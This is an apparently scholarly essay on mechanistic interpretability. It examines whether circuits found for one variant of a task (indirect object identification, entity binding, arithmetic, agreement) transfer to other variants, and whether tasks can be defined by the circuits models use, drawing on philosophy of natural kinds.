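Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for pairs that transferred neither way.

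### What a one-way result can mean

When a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another but not the reverse, Rai and colleagues suggest that either one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or the two mechanisms are distinct and partly overlap. Some of the IOI results fit the first explanation well. In all three models, the circuit for prompts with three people worked on prompts with two, but the two-person circuit failed on three-person prompts. In Llama, the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on the three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. A model plausibly needs everything it uses for the easier two-person prompts, plus something more, to handle the three-person ones.

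Another explanation is that some variants yield poor circuits. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three boxes had a faithfulness of 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for the other six list lengths all scored higher on those prompts, and the three-box circuit fell well short on all of theirs. So six of Qwen's 39 one-way results in entity binding come from one weak circuit and are little evidence about mechanisms.

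The rule also does not penalise scores that are too high. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, while the circuit found on two-box prompts scored 1.11. The rule counts this as a successful transfer because there is no shortfall, but a circuit whose effect is about twice the full model's does not describe the model accurately. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that a circuit can score highly on another task because it leaves out components that work against the correct answer. A rule that also penalised scores that are too high would probably reclassify a number of pairs.

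### The last item in a list

The largest gap that Rai and colleagues highlight is in entity binding on Qwen2.5-7B. Every prompt lists eight objects with their boxes, and the variants differ only in which position the question is about. The table gives the faithfulness of three sets of circuits.

| Queried position | Circuit found on that position | Circuit for position 1 | Circuit for position 8 |
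|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth position, the circuit found for that position scores 0.93, while the circuit found for the first position scores 0.27. The paper's main text says the first position's circuit drops to 0.27 from 0.93 on its own questions, but the detailed results give its score on those questions as 0.80. The eighth position's circuit does work on questions about the first position, so transfer between this pair counts as one-way.

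Rai and colleagues observe that edge overlap falls steadily as positions get further apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and last. They describe transfer as weakening in the same way, but the scores seem to drop abruptly at the eighth and last position. The first position's circuit works fairly well on positions up to the seventh, then its score falls sharply on the eighth. The circuits for positions 2 to 6 also do badly on the eighth, scoring between 0.29 and 0.63. Answering questions about the last item seems to require edges that most of the other circuits lack.

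A change in the positions of the relevant words does not explain this on its own, because EAP-IG adds up an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge is in the circuit either everywhere or nowhere. But an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a total near zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this cancellation for IOI in GPT-2 small, using plain EAP. Between rankings with and without cancellation, 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges differed, compared with 3.9 percent between different subsets of the data. Circuits found by adding up scores over positions may therefore miss edges that matter at particular positions.

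### The two-way failures

Rai and colleagues' strongest evidence for different mechanisms within a task, in their view, is that the circuit for each of two variants fails on the other. For each variant, the table below gives the score of the other variant's circuit, with the score of the variant's own circuit in brackets.

| Model and task | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Edge overlap |
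|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Names, letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.30 |
| Llama, IOI | Names, letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) | 0.38 |
| Qwen, IOI | Names, letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) | 0.39 |
| Llama, IOI | Three people, extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) | 0.47 |
| Llama, entity binding | Positions 1 and 8 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) | 0.45 |
| Qwen, entity binding | Positions 3 and 8 | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) | 0.46 |
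| Qwen, entity binding | Positions 4 and 8 | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.48 |

The two Qwen pairs are weaker cases than the label suggests. The circuit for position 8 scores 0.96 on position 3, and position 3's own circuit scores 1.08, which is further from the full model. On position 4, the same position 8 circuit misses the noise floor by less than 0.01.

Replacing names with letters is the only change for which, in every model, neither version's circuit explains the other version. The replacement changes more than the vocabulary, though a person would hardly see it as a new problem. Each name becomes two words, and the prompt ends in "gave a drink to Person" instead of "gave a drink to", so the model has to complete a label that the prompt has already begun. The experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of switching to letters.

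### A circuit that works too well

An earlier study of GPT-2 small seemed to show much better transfer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head IOI circuit from 2022 on prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice. The algorithm crosses out every repeated name, which leaves no name to output. In a longer variant, Mary's name occurs three times.

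The full model still preferred "Mary", though less strongly than before. The isolated circuit hardly weakened at all.

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues attributed the circuit's success to the way they had isolated it. They fixed every path outside the circuit at its average value. An ordinary prompt repeats only the name "John", so in the original circuit only the second "John" feeds the duplicate token heads. The paths from the second "Mary" are outside the circuit, so the test removes their effect. The S-inhibition heads then draw attention away only from "John", not from "Mary", and the circuit gives the right answer.

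The researchers call this artefact "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head (8,6), which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends to "John" more than twice as much in the isolated circuit.

They also searched for new circuits on the new prompts, using the 2022 method, and found the same 26 heads and no others. The new circuits keep the original 110 edges and add only edges from the extra mentions of "Mary", 10 when the name occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. These edges make the circuit worse at the task, which brings it closer to the model. With them, the circuit's logit difference is 77 percent of the model's when the name occurs twice and 78 percent when it occurs three times. For the doubled name, the match to the model improves only slightly, from 29 percent too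 high to 23 percent too low.

That GPT-2 small reuses the heads is good evidence that it handles the doubled names with much the same parts as before. The original circuit's high score is not good evidence for this, because it is an artifact of the test. Measuring overlap would not have revealed the problem, since the original circuit has an overlap of 0.92 with the new one for doubled names.

Rai and colleagues' "extra sentence" variant adds "Mary was talking on the phone" to the middle of a nearly identical prompt. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on this variant, slightly higher than the variant's own circuit, which scored 0.56. When the researchers scored edges by direct patching instead of EAP-IG, the two circuits did almost equally well on both variants. These results agree with the circuit reuse that Nainani and colleagues found. In Llama, however, the ordinary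 circuit scored 0.83 on the extra-sentence prompts, lower than the 0.98 of the variant's own circuit.

### Several mechanisms under one label

Studies of models' internal computation also find variety within single tasks. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) studied entity binding by copying a model's internal state from one prompt to another. They designed the prompts so that each candidate mechanism would give a different answer. In their example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks about Tim. The second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks about Ann.

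The researchers take the state at the last token of the second prompt and insert it into the model's run on the original prompt. If that state encodes the second position in the list, the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. If it encodes a direct pointer to the answer word, the model should answer "pie".

In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2 2B's behaviour, and the name and the pointer played a larger part. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion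 parameters.

This supports the finding that position matters. But if the first and last items both rely on position, their circuits should be similar, and in Qwen and Llama they overlap less than those of any other two positions. Perhaps the models encode "first" and "last" through different edges, or process lists of eight differently from lists of 20. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the mechanisms operate together on the same prompt, in proportions that vary along the list, so it may not be possible to assign each prompt to a single mechanism.

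Arithmetic has the opposite problem, because one circuit can work across several operations while its neurons follow different rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Many of the individual neurons in its MLP blocks follow a narrow rule of thumb. One neuron, for instance, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they produce the answer.

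About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, and different sums within one operation also used different neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the rule than on other prompts. The near-perfect transfer in addition therefore shows that all the variants use the same heads, MLP blocks and edges, but not that the neurons inside the blocks do the same thing on every sum.

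### Which changes a circuit survives

A circuit found on one variant matched the other variant's own circuit in 172 of 272 transfers (63 percent), counting each direction separately. A shared task label is therefore some evidence that a circuit will transfer, but how much depends on what changes between the variants.

Rai and colleagues found that Llama's circuits for three phrasings of addition problems were practically interchangeable. *All for One* (2025) also reports a subgraph for mental arithmetic that works on a variety of input styles. However, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that when models do not use their circuit for numerical problems on a verbal problem, they almost always get it wrong. Llama was the only model Rai and colleagues tested on addition, and it solved at least 96.8 percent of the problems in every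 format. The circuits may have transferred so well partly because the model had already mastered all the formats.

Agreement circuits also seem to keep working when the sentence changes in many ways. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports one that controls agreement across templates and still works after most small changes, though not when an adverb comes before the verb. Transfer involving the simplest template worked in only one direction. This is still more transfer than one would expect from the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small, which shared almost no edges.

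In IOI, a circuit found on one name order sometimes works on the other. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, nearly matching the ABBA circuit's 0.59. Direct patching showed the same asymmetry. So a circuit can transfer in one direction even though Franco and colleagues could cleanly separate the two name orders by their edges. Transfer was also one-way in Llama, while in Qwen both circuits transferred.

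The effects of changing a task's difficulty are more predictable, at least in indirect object identification (IOI), where a circuit found on the harder variant with three people worked on the easier one in every model. A shared task label is the least reliable guide to whether a circuit will work on another version when that version replaces names with letters or moves the question to the last item of a list.

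## What would it mean to define a task by the circuit a model uses?

Defining a task by its circuit means grouping prompts by how a model processes them, regardless of what people think the prompts have in common. Wu and colleagues propose this at the end of their paper, where they define a task as the collection of samples that engage the same circuit. They contrast this model-centred notion with the human one that researchers use now, and they concede that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit. The proposal is therefore a sketch, and most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as the same circuit.

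### The competing definitions

Wu and colleagues informally describe the human notion of a task as a set of prompts that a person could handle with a single, unified algorithm. IOI is one task by that test, but in GPT-2 small it is two by the model-centred definition, because the circuits fall into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster.

The human version is less exact than it looks because it depends on what makes an algorithm "unified". Wu and colleagues describe a model with redundant algorithms as one that applies algorithm A to template A, algorithm B to template B, and so on. But a list of such rules is also an algorithm that a person could follow. Whether an algorithm is unified is easy to judge for IOI but harder for subject–verb agreement, because "match the verb to its subject" sounds like one rule, while finding the subject takes different steps in different sentence patterns.

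Rai and colleagues separate examples by mechanism instead of by circuit. They want circuit studies to aim for mechanism-specific circuits, each covering the examples that rely on the same underlying computation. If two prompts engage different edges that compute the same thing, they belong to two tasks under Wu and colleagues' definition but call for only one mechanism-specific circuit. Nobody can observe a mechanism directly, though, so Rai and colleagues group prompts by their attribution scores and treat each group as a hypothesis about a shared mechanism.

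Franco and colleagues take the circuit of a single prompt as the unit of study and look at how these circuits cluster, but they don't redefine the task. Wu and colleagues see this as a move to a finer level of analysis. They themselves conclude from the same kind of evidence that something is wrong with current models and with the current notion of a task.

### The case for grouping by circuit

Wu and colleagues' first reason for their definition is that it is operational. Even if two researchers never agree on whether replacing "Mary" with "Person X" leaves the problem unchanged, they can still extract a circuit for each prompt and compare the circuits.

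Grouping by circuit also avoids the assumption that the model shares human categories. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, discuss a similar case from psychology, the horse Clever Hans. Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for the questioner's unconscious reactions to the right answer. A test based only on answers would have grouped him with people who calculate. Comparing mechanisms separates them and explains why Hans would fail when he couldn't see the questioner. Language models may produce right answers by equally unexpected routes. They may also treat prompts as alike when people have no common name for them, and Rai and colleagues expect some of their groups to have no description that people can understand.

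The most useful argument concerns interventions, in which researchers alter circuits to change what a model does, for example to improve its arithmetic or make it refuse fewer requests. If all the prompts in a task engage one circuit, changing that circuit should affect them all in a similar way. Wu and colleagues report an intervention that did not transfer between two agreement prompts. They tried to promote plural verbs in one prompt by patching a circuit they had found on the other, but the model favoured singular verbs. They suggest using circuit similarity across templates as a rough measure of confidence in an intervention.

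This argument makes the definition falsifiable, but it is also the least tested of the three. Among Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, edge overlap was practically the same for those that transferred both ways and those that transferred one way, so groups based on overlap may poorly predict where an intervention will work. A proper test would alter the circuit of one group of prompts and measure the effect inside and outside the group, and one agreement example falls well short of that.

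### When two circuits count as the same

A definition that sorts prompts into separate tasks needs a matching relation that is symmetric and transitive. Symmetry means that if prompt A matches prompt B, then B matches A. Transitivity means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Without both properties, the same matches can be compatible with several groupings.

Exact identity of circuits has both properties but is far too strict. Circuits change when researchers just resample the prompts. If every edge had to match, nearly every prompt would be its own task.

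An alternative is to count two prompts as the same task when their circuits overlap above some cut-off, but this relation need not be transitive. Suppose three prompts have circuits of eight edges each: A has edges 1 to 8, B has edges 3 to 10, and C has edges 5 to 12. If the cut-off is six shared edges, A and B count as the same task, and so do B and C, but A and C don't because they share only four.

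| Pair | Shared edges | Edges in either circuit | Overlap | Match at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B and C | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A and C | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | No |

B counts as the same task as A and as C, but A and C count as different tasks. Moving the cut-off only changes the number of tasks, which is three at 0.65 and one at 0.3.

Real circuits form such chains too. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues' entity-binding circuits for neighbouring positions in a list of eight overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions overlapped by 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, each circuit matches the next, but the first doesn't match the last.

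A clustering algorithm always returns groups, but only because it adds its own rule for forming them. One common rule adds a circuit to a group if it matches any member, which puts A, B and C together. Franco and colleagues' algorithm uses average distances. If it merges A and B first, the average overlap of C with the pair is (0.60 + 0.33) / 2, or about 0.47, so C stays out at a cut-off of 0.5. But B and C are as close as A and B, and merging B and C first would leave out A instead.

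Transfer has the advantage of testing what a circuit does, but it is often not symmetric, as sameness must be. Of the 136 pairs, 86 transferred in one direction only. In some of these cases, one variant's mechanism may include the other's. One could use inclusion to arrange tasks in a hierarchy, but that would not give a set of separate tasks.

A looser definition would put prompts in the same task if one circuit is faithful on all of them. This is too easy to satisfy, because the complete model is faithful on everything. Limiting the circuit's size doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues used an even mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B with 5 percent of the model's edges. It was about as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task.

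### Heads, edges, signals and neurons

The number of tasks also depends on which parts of the model the researcher compares. Franco and colleagues ran a version of IOI with English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts on the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. But when they compared the signals that pass between components, the circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each name order, by language.

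So a Spanish and a French prompt with the same name order count as one task at the level of components, but may count as two at the level of signals. The finer grouping doesn't look like noise, because the average distance between two languages' circuits rose with their grammatical distance (correlation 0.83) and their distance in the family tree (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. But four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

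The effect is stronger at the level of single neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits for different inputs to one task share some whole components, but almost no neurons appear in all of them. A strict neuron-level definition would split up almost any task. Researchers can also mix units. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, builds its circuits from whole attention heads and individual MLP neurons, each at a particular token position.

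Which of these units to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing heads needs to know which prompts share heads. Grouping prompts by shared components is too coarse for someone who wants to change what a head responds to, because they need to know which prompts share signals.

### One model at a time

A circuit belongs to a particular model, so a task defined by a circuit does too. Evidence from Franco and colleagues suggests that IOI is roughly two tasks in GPT-2 small, divided by name order, and a larger number in Pythia-160M, divided by phrasing. Under this definition, we can only say whether IOI is one task for a particular model.

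Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three larger models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Two of them, OLMo and OLMoE, were trained on similar data, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with average values, and measured how often the model still ranked the right name first. The table gives the change in percentage points.

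| Model | Accuracy before | Without previous-token heads | Without name mover heads | Without S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

Pythia depends most on heads that attend to the preceding token, OLMo on S-inhibition heads, and OLMoE on name movers. Pythia also has heads that attend to the right name, as name movers should, but they are not needed for the answer, and accuracy rises slightly without them. Xu also tested greater-than, a variable-binding task, and sequences such as the days of the week. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model had both the same type of head as the main cause and a similar effect size.

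These results come from a few heads per test, not complete circuits, and some of the effects are hard to separate from chance. Removing random heads from the same layers of OLMo lowered performance by nearly 10 points on average, compared with 17 for the name movers. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57 percent of IOI prompts. The 2022 study found 99.3 percent, so the prompts or the scoring probably differ in an important way. The comparison between the three larger models is still good evidence that models can perform the same human-defined task using different types of solution.

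It is unclear what "the same circuit" would mean across models. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same heads to do the same job in a model retrained from a different random starting point. Trott proposes comparing circuits on five other grounds: what they do, when they appear in training, how deep in the model they sit, how they connect to other parts, and where they lie in the space of weights. Some of these comparisons work for simple mechanisms. For example, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar points in training across nine random seeds of each of four small Pythia models.

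Trott considers function the most important of the five, and would judge it by whether disabling each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. This test requires a description of the behaviour that doesn't depend on either model's circuit, such as "gives the indirect object". So comparing circuits across models still requires a human category.

Researchers can partly get around this by comparing the groupings instead of the circuits. They can give two models the same prompts, cluster each model's circuits separately, and check whether the same prompts are grouped together in both. This doesn't require matching heads between the models. Franco and colleagues in effect used this method to show that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M divide the IOI prompts differently.

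### The human choices behind a circuit

The proposal may also be circular. *Same Task, Different Circuits* describes a circuit as the smallest set of connected components that perform the computations "required for a specific task or prompt". If defining a circuit requires a task, the circuit can't be used to define that task. A circuit for a single prompt avoids this problem, because researchers don't need to group prompts before finding it, as they do when they average over a dataset.

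Single-prompt circuits remove only part of the problem, because most search methods still need a metric and a corrupted prompt. For agreement, the metric compares the probabilities of singular and plural verbs. Researchers chose those verbs because they had already classified the prompt as agreement. If they had asked a different question about "The keys on the cabinet", such as why the model predicts a verb at all, they would probably have found different edges. A prompt therefore has a circuit only relative to a question about the model's output, and it may belong to two tasks if researchers ask two questions about it.

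Xu's results for OLMoE show how much the choice of measure can matter. When Xu disabled the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference between the two names, which is the field's usual measure, fell from 3.95 to 0.95. On the same prompts, the model still ranked the right name first about as often as before. The heads therefore matter a great deal for IOI when measured by logit difference, but have little or no effect when measured by how often the right name ranks first.

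The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues avoids one of these choices. It needs no corrupted prompt, so nobody has to decide what the original should contrast with. Three human decisions remain:

- The trace starts from an output that the researcher selects, which for IOI is the correct name.
- The threshold for a head's attention comes from a rule of thumb that Franco and colleagues apply per model and dataset, so a prior grouping of prompts can still affect the result.
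- They traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. The clusters leave open whether a wrong answer comes from the usual circuit working badly or from a different circuit.

Starting each trace from the token the model ranks first would remove the need for an answer key and would include the cases the model gets wrong. In some cases, it would also explain a different behaviour from the one researchers set out to study. On about 41 percent of Xu's IOI prompts, OLMoE ranked a function word or punctuation mark above both names. A trace from that token would explain why the model didn't produce a name, which is not what IOI researchers want to know.

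Still, these choices don't determine the outcome. Franco and colleagues used the same prompts, kind of starting point and procedure for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, yet the two models' circuits grouped along different lines, so the difference came from the models. The circularity is a reason to state the choices openly, but it is not enough to dismiss the definition.

### Splitting and lumping by mechanism

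Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether mechanisms can settle how to classify things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural if it matches divisions that exist in the world independently of what people want or do. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many biological kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together.

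This suggests a policy for correcting categories, which Onishi and Serpico (2021) illustrate with psychiatry in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*. Under this policy, doctors would split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to rest on two kinds of mechanism, and merge major and minor depression if both turned out to rest on one kind. Wu and colleagues' definition amounts to the same policy for grouping prompts into tasks.

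Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that the policy can't produce categories free of human interests, because those interests already affect how scientists identify mechanisms. Craver says they affect three decisions, and each has a counterpart in circuit research.

The first is where one mechanism ends and another begins. Francken and colleagues ask whether the power source of an electromagnet is part of the magnet or only a background condition. The same question applies to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is often crucial in GPT-2 small whatever the task. If researchers count it as part of every circuit, all circuits look more alike. In practice, the choice of corrupted prompt usually settles this, because an edge that carries the same value on the original and corrupted prompts gets a score of zero. Brain researchers do something similar when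 they subtract activity in a control condition from activity during a test. As Francken and colleagues observe, they have to choose the test before they can say which parts of the brain are relevant.

The second decision is how much detail to consider when judging whether two mechanisms are of the same type. No two instances of a biological mechanism are identical down to the atom, so every judgement of sameness ignores some differences. Head (9,9) in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both name orders, but the signals that direct its attention differ between the two orders, so it counts as one mechanism in a coarse description and two in a finer one.

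The third is which mechanism defines the kind when several are involved. In Onishi and Serpico's account, one mechanism may directly produce a set of symptoms, while different causes can trigger it. Similarly, in the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, different signals lead to a common copying step. Researchers get one task if they classify prompts by that last step, but two if they classify them by the route to it.

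Craver's objection is that even a complete causal description leaves open which differences should count. Better access to the system therefore doesn't answer it, even though interpretability researchers can read every weight of an open model and repeat a run exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

How damaging this is depends on what we want from the definition. Onishi and Serpico examine two later attempts to define natural kinds without Boyd's mechanisms, and conclude that no satisfactory account can eliminate human interests. They also note a common reply, that a category can depend on a purpose and still be objective. Francken and colleagues similarly hold that many groupings are legitimate, as long as they respect the causal structure. By that standard, circuit-based tasks can mark real differences in how a model processes prompts, though they can't be the model's own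 list of tasks, independent of the questions people ask.

Francken and colleagues also describe a circle much like the one in circuit research. Psychologists use several tests to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back a prepared action. To check that two tests measure the same ability, neuroscientists look for a common mechanism, but to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, they need to know which ability they are trying to explain. Francken and colleagues don't think this circle is vicious, because each pass can correct the previous one. The study of temperature, for example, began with the feeling of hotness and gradually moved away from it. But they oppose reforms that start from the brain alone, and Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, proposes building categories mainly by systematising behaviour.

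Finding two mechanisms does not always require splitting one kind into two. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, explored the limits of that inference using the separation of memory for facts and events from memory for skills. Something similar may be true of circuits, because two circuits with different edges can sometimes do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, reports transfer scores of 0.81 to 0.99 between conditions that differ in how common the words are.

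### What a workable definition needs

With its hidden choices written out, the model-centred definition might look like this:

$$T = \{\,x : d\big(C_{M,u,q}(x),\, C^{*}\big) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $C_{M,u,q}(x)$ is the circuit that a given search method finds for prompt $x$ in model $M$, where $u$ is the type of unit compared (heads, edges, neurons or signals) and $q$ is the question asked about the output. $C^{*}$ is a reference circuit, $d$ is a distance such as 1 minus the Jaccard index, and $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off. A prompt belongs to the task if its circuit is within $\varepsilon$ of $C^{*}$. A statement such as "IOI is two tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, search method, units, question, reference circuit, distance and cut-off.

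If a task is defined by a fixed reference circuit, matching doesn't have to be transitive, because each prompt only has to match the reference and not every other member. However, tasks can then overlap. In the example with three circuits and a cut-off of 0.5, the task around A contains A and B, the task around C contains B and C, and the task around B contains all three. A workable definition has to either allow a prompt to belong to several tasks or add and justify a rule for choosing among them.

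Researchers should base the cut-off on measurement, splitting a task only where its circuits are clearly further apart than circuits for the same template usually are. The groups should also stay roughly the same under a different search method or a slightly different cut-off. If the groups change with the unit, as the grouping of the four languages does in mGPT, reporting both the coarse and the fine grouping makes more sense than picking one.

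The definition must also cover prompts outside the set used to form the groups, which Rai and colleagues list as an open problem. A simple solution is to trace the new prompt and measure its distance from a reference circuit, but prompts that the model gets wrong would need the same treatment.

Finally, the groups should predict something that researchers did not use to form them. For agreement in GPT-2 small, researchers could use a circuit from one of the two groups of templates to push the model towards plural verbs, then check whether the effect holds throughout that group and weakens or reverses in the other.

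## Can two different circuits carry out the same computation?

The most serious objection to counting tasks by their circuits is that two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation. If a model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, a search might return one route for some prompts and another for others. Grouping prompts by edges would then split a task that the model handles in a single way. Two studies from 2026 make this case for language models. One changes only how common the words in a prompt are, and the other deliberately searches for circuits with different edges.

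### Changing only how common the words are

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues gave a simple copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model should produce the target word next. The words don't form a sentence, and the same rule applies whichever words are used.

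The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. For each condition, they ran ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time, on three fresh sets of prompts. This gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

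| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Circuit's accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in every model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. But a circuit from one band did almost as well on the other bands as on its own, so the differences in edges don't show that the models have a special way of copying rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

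Repeated searches within a single band showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the other two as on its own prompts.

To see which edges matter, the researchers isolated the core of edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions. This core alone kept between 14 and 71 percent of a full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over. That share was lowest in Pythia-70M, at 81 percent.

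They define a band-specific edge as one that appears in only one condition. In all five models, however, the rise on the same band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably added every edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share. If so, the 81 to 97 percent is another measure of how well complete circuits transfer, and is weak evidence about edges unique to one band. A looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, is more informative about those unique edges. It closed at least 99 percent of the gap in the models above 70 million parameters, which leaves almost nothing for the unique edges to contribute.

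A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement with a single sentence pattern and nouns of varying frequency. The circuits again transferred well between bands. Only Pythia-410M's circuit did reliably better on the band it came from, by just 1.9 percentage points.

### Swapping internal states

A circuit can transfer even when the model uses two different mechanisms, because it may contain enough edges for both. Interchange interventions test more directly whether the mechanism is the same. The researcher copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their entity-binding experiments, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the model used that state in the same way on both prompts.

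Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and copied it into a prompt from another. If the first prompt's target was "river" and the second's was "candle", the model should then answer "river". In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, this worked at least 94 percent of the time for every pair of bands. The success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands.

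These percentages are weaker evidence for a common mechanism than they appear, because they come from swaps late in the network. The swap worked best at the final layer in the three smallest models and at the third-from-last layer in the other two. By then the state at the last token probably contains the answer, so copying it would transfer the answer however the model had found it. The experiment does show that the answer has a common format. To compare mechanisms, researchers would have to swap an intermediate result.

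The models do treat rare words differently in one respect. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer, the prediction settled 78 to 90 percent of the way through the network for rare words and 61 to 72 percent for common ones. The gap remained after they corrected for a known bias in this decoding method. A swap at the last layer could not have revealed this difference. The same circuit could still produce both timings, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

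### Keeping an edge or keeping a component

How a researcher tests a circuit determines whether differences between edges can show up. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the selected edges intact. Source-level evaluation leaves all of a component's outgoing edges intact if at least one of them is selected, so it can't distinguish circuits that select different edges from the same components.

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from one head to a later MLP block, but not the edge from that head to the output. An edge-level test cuts the edge to the output, while a source-level test keeps it. Two circuits that include different edges from the same heads would therefore count as identical in the source-level test.

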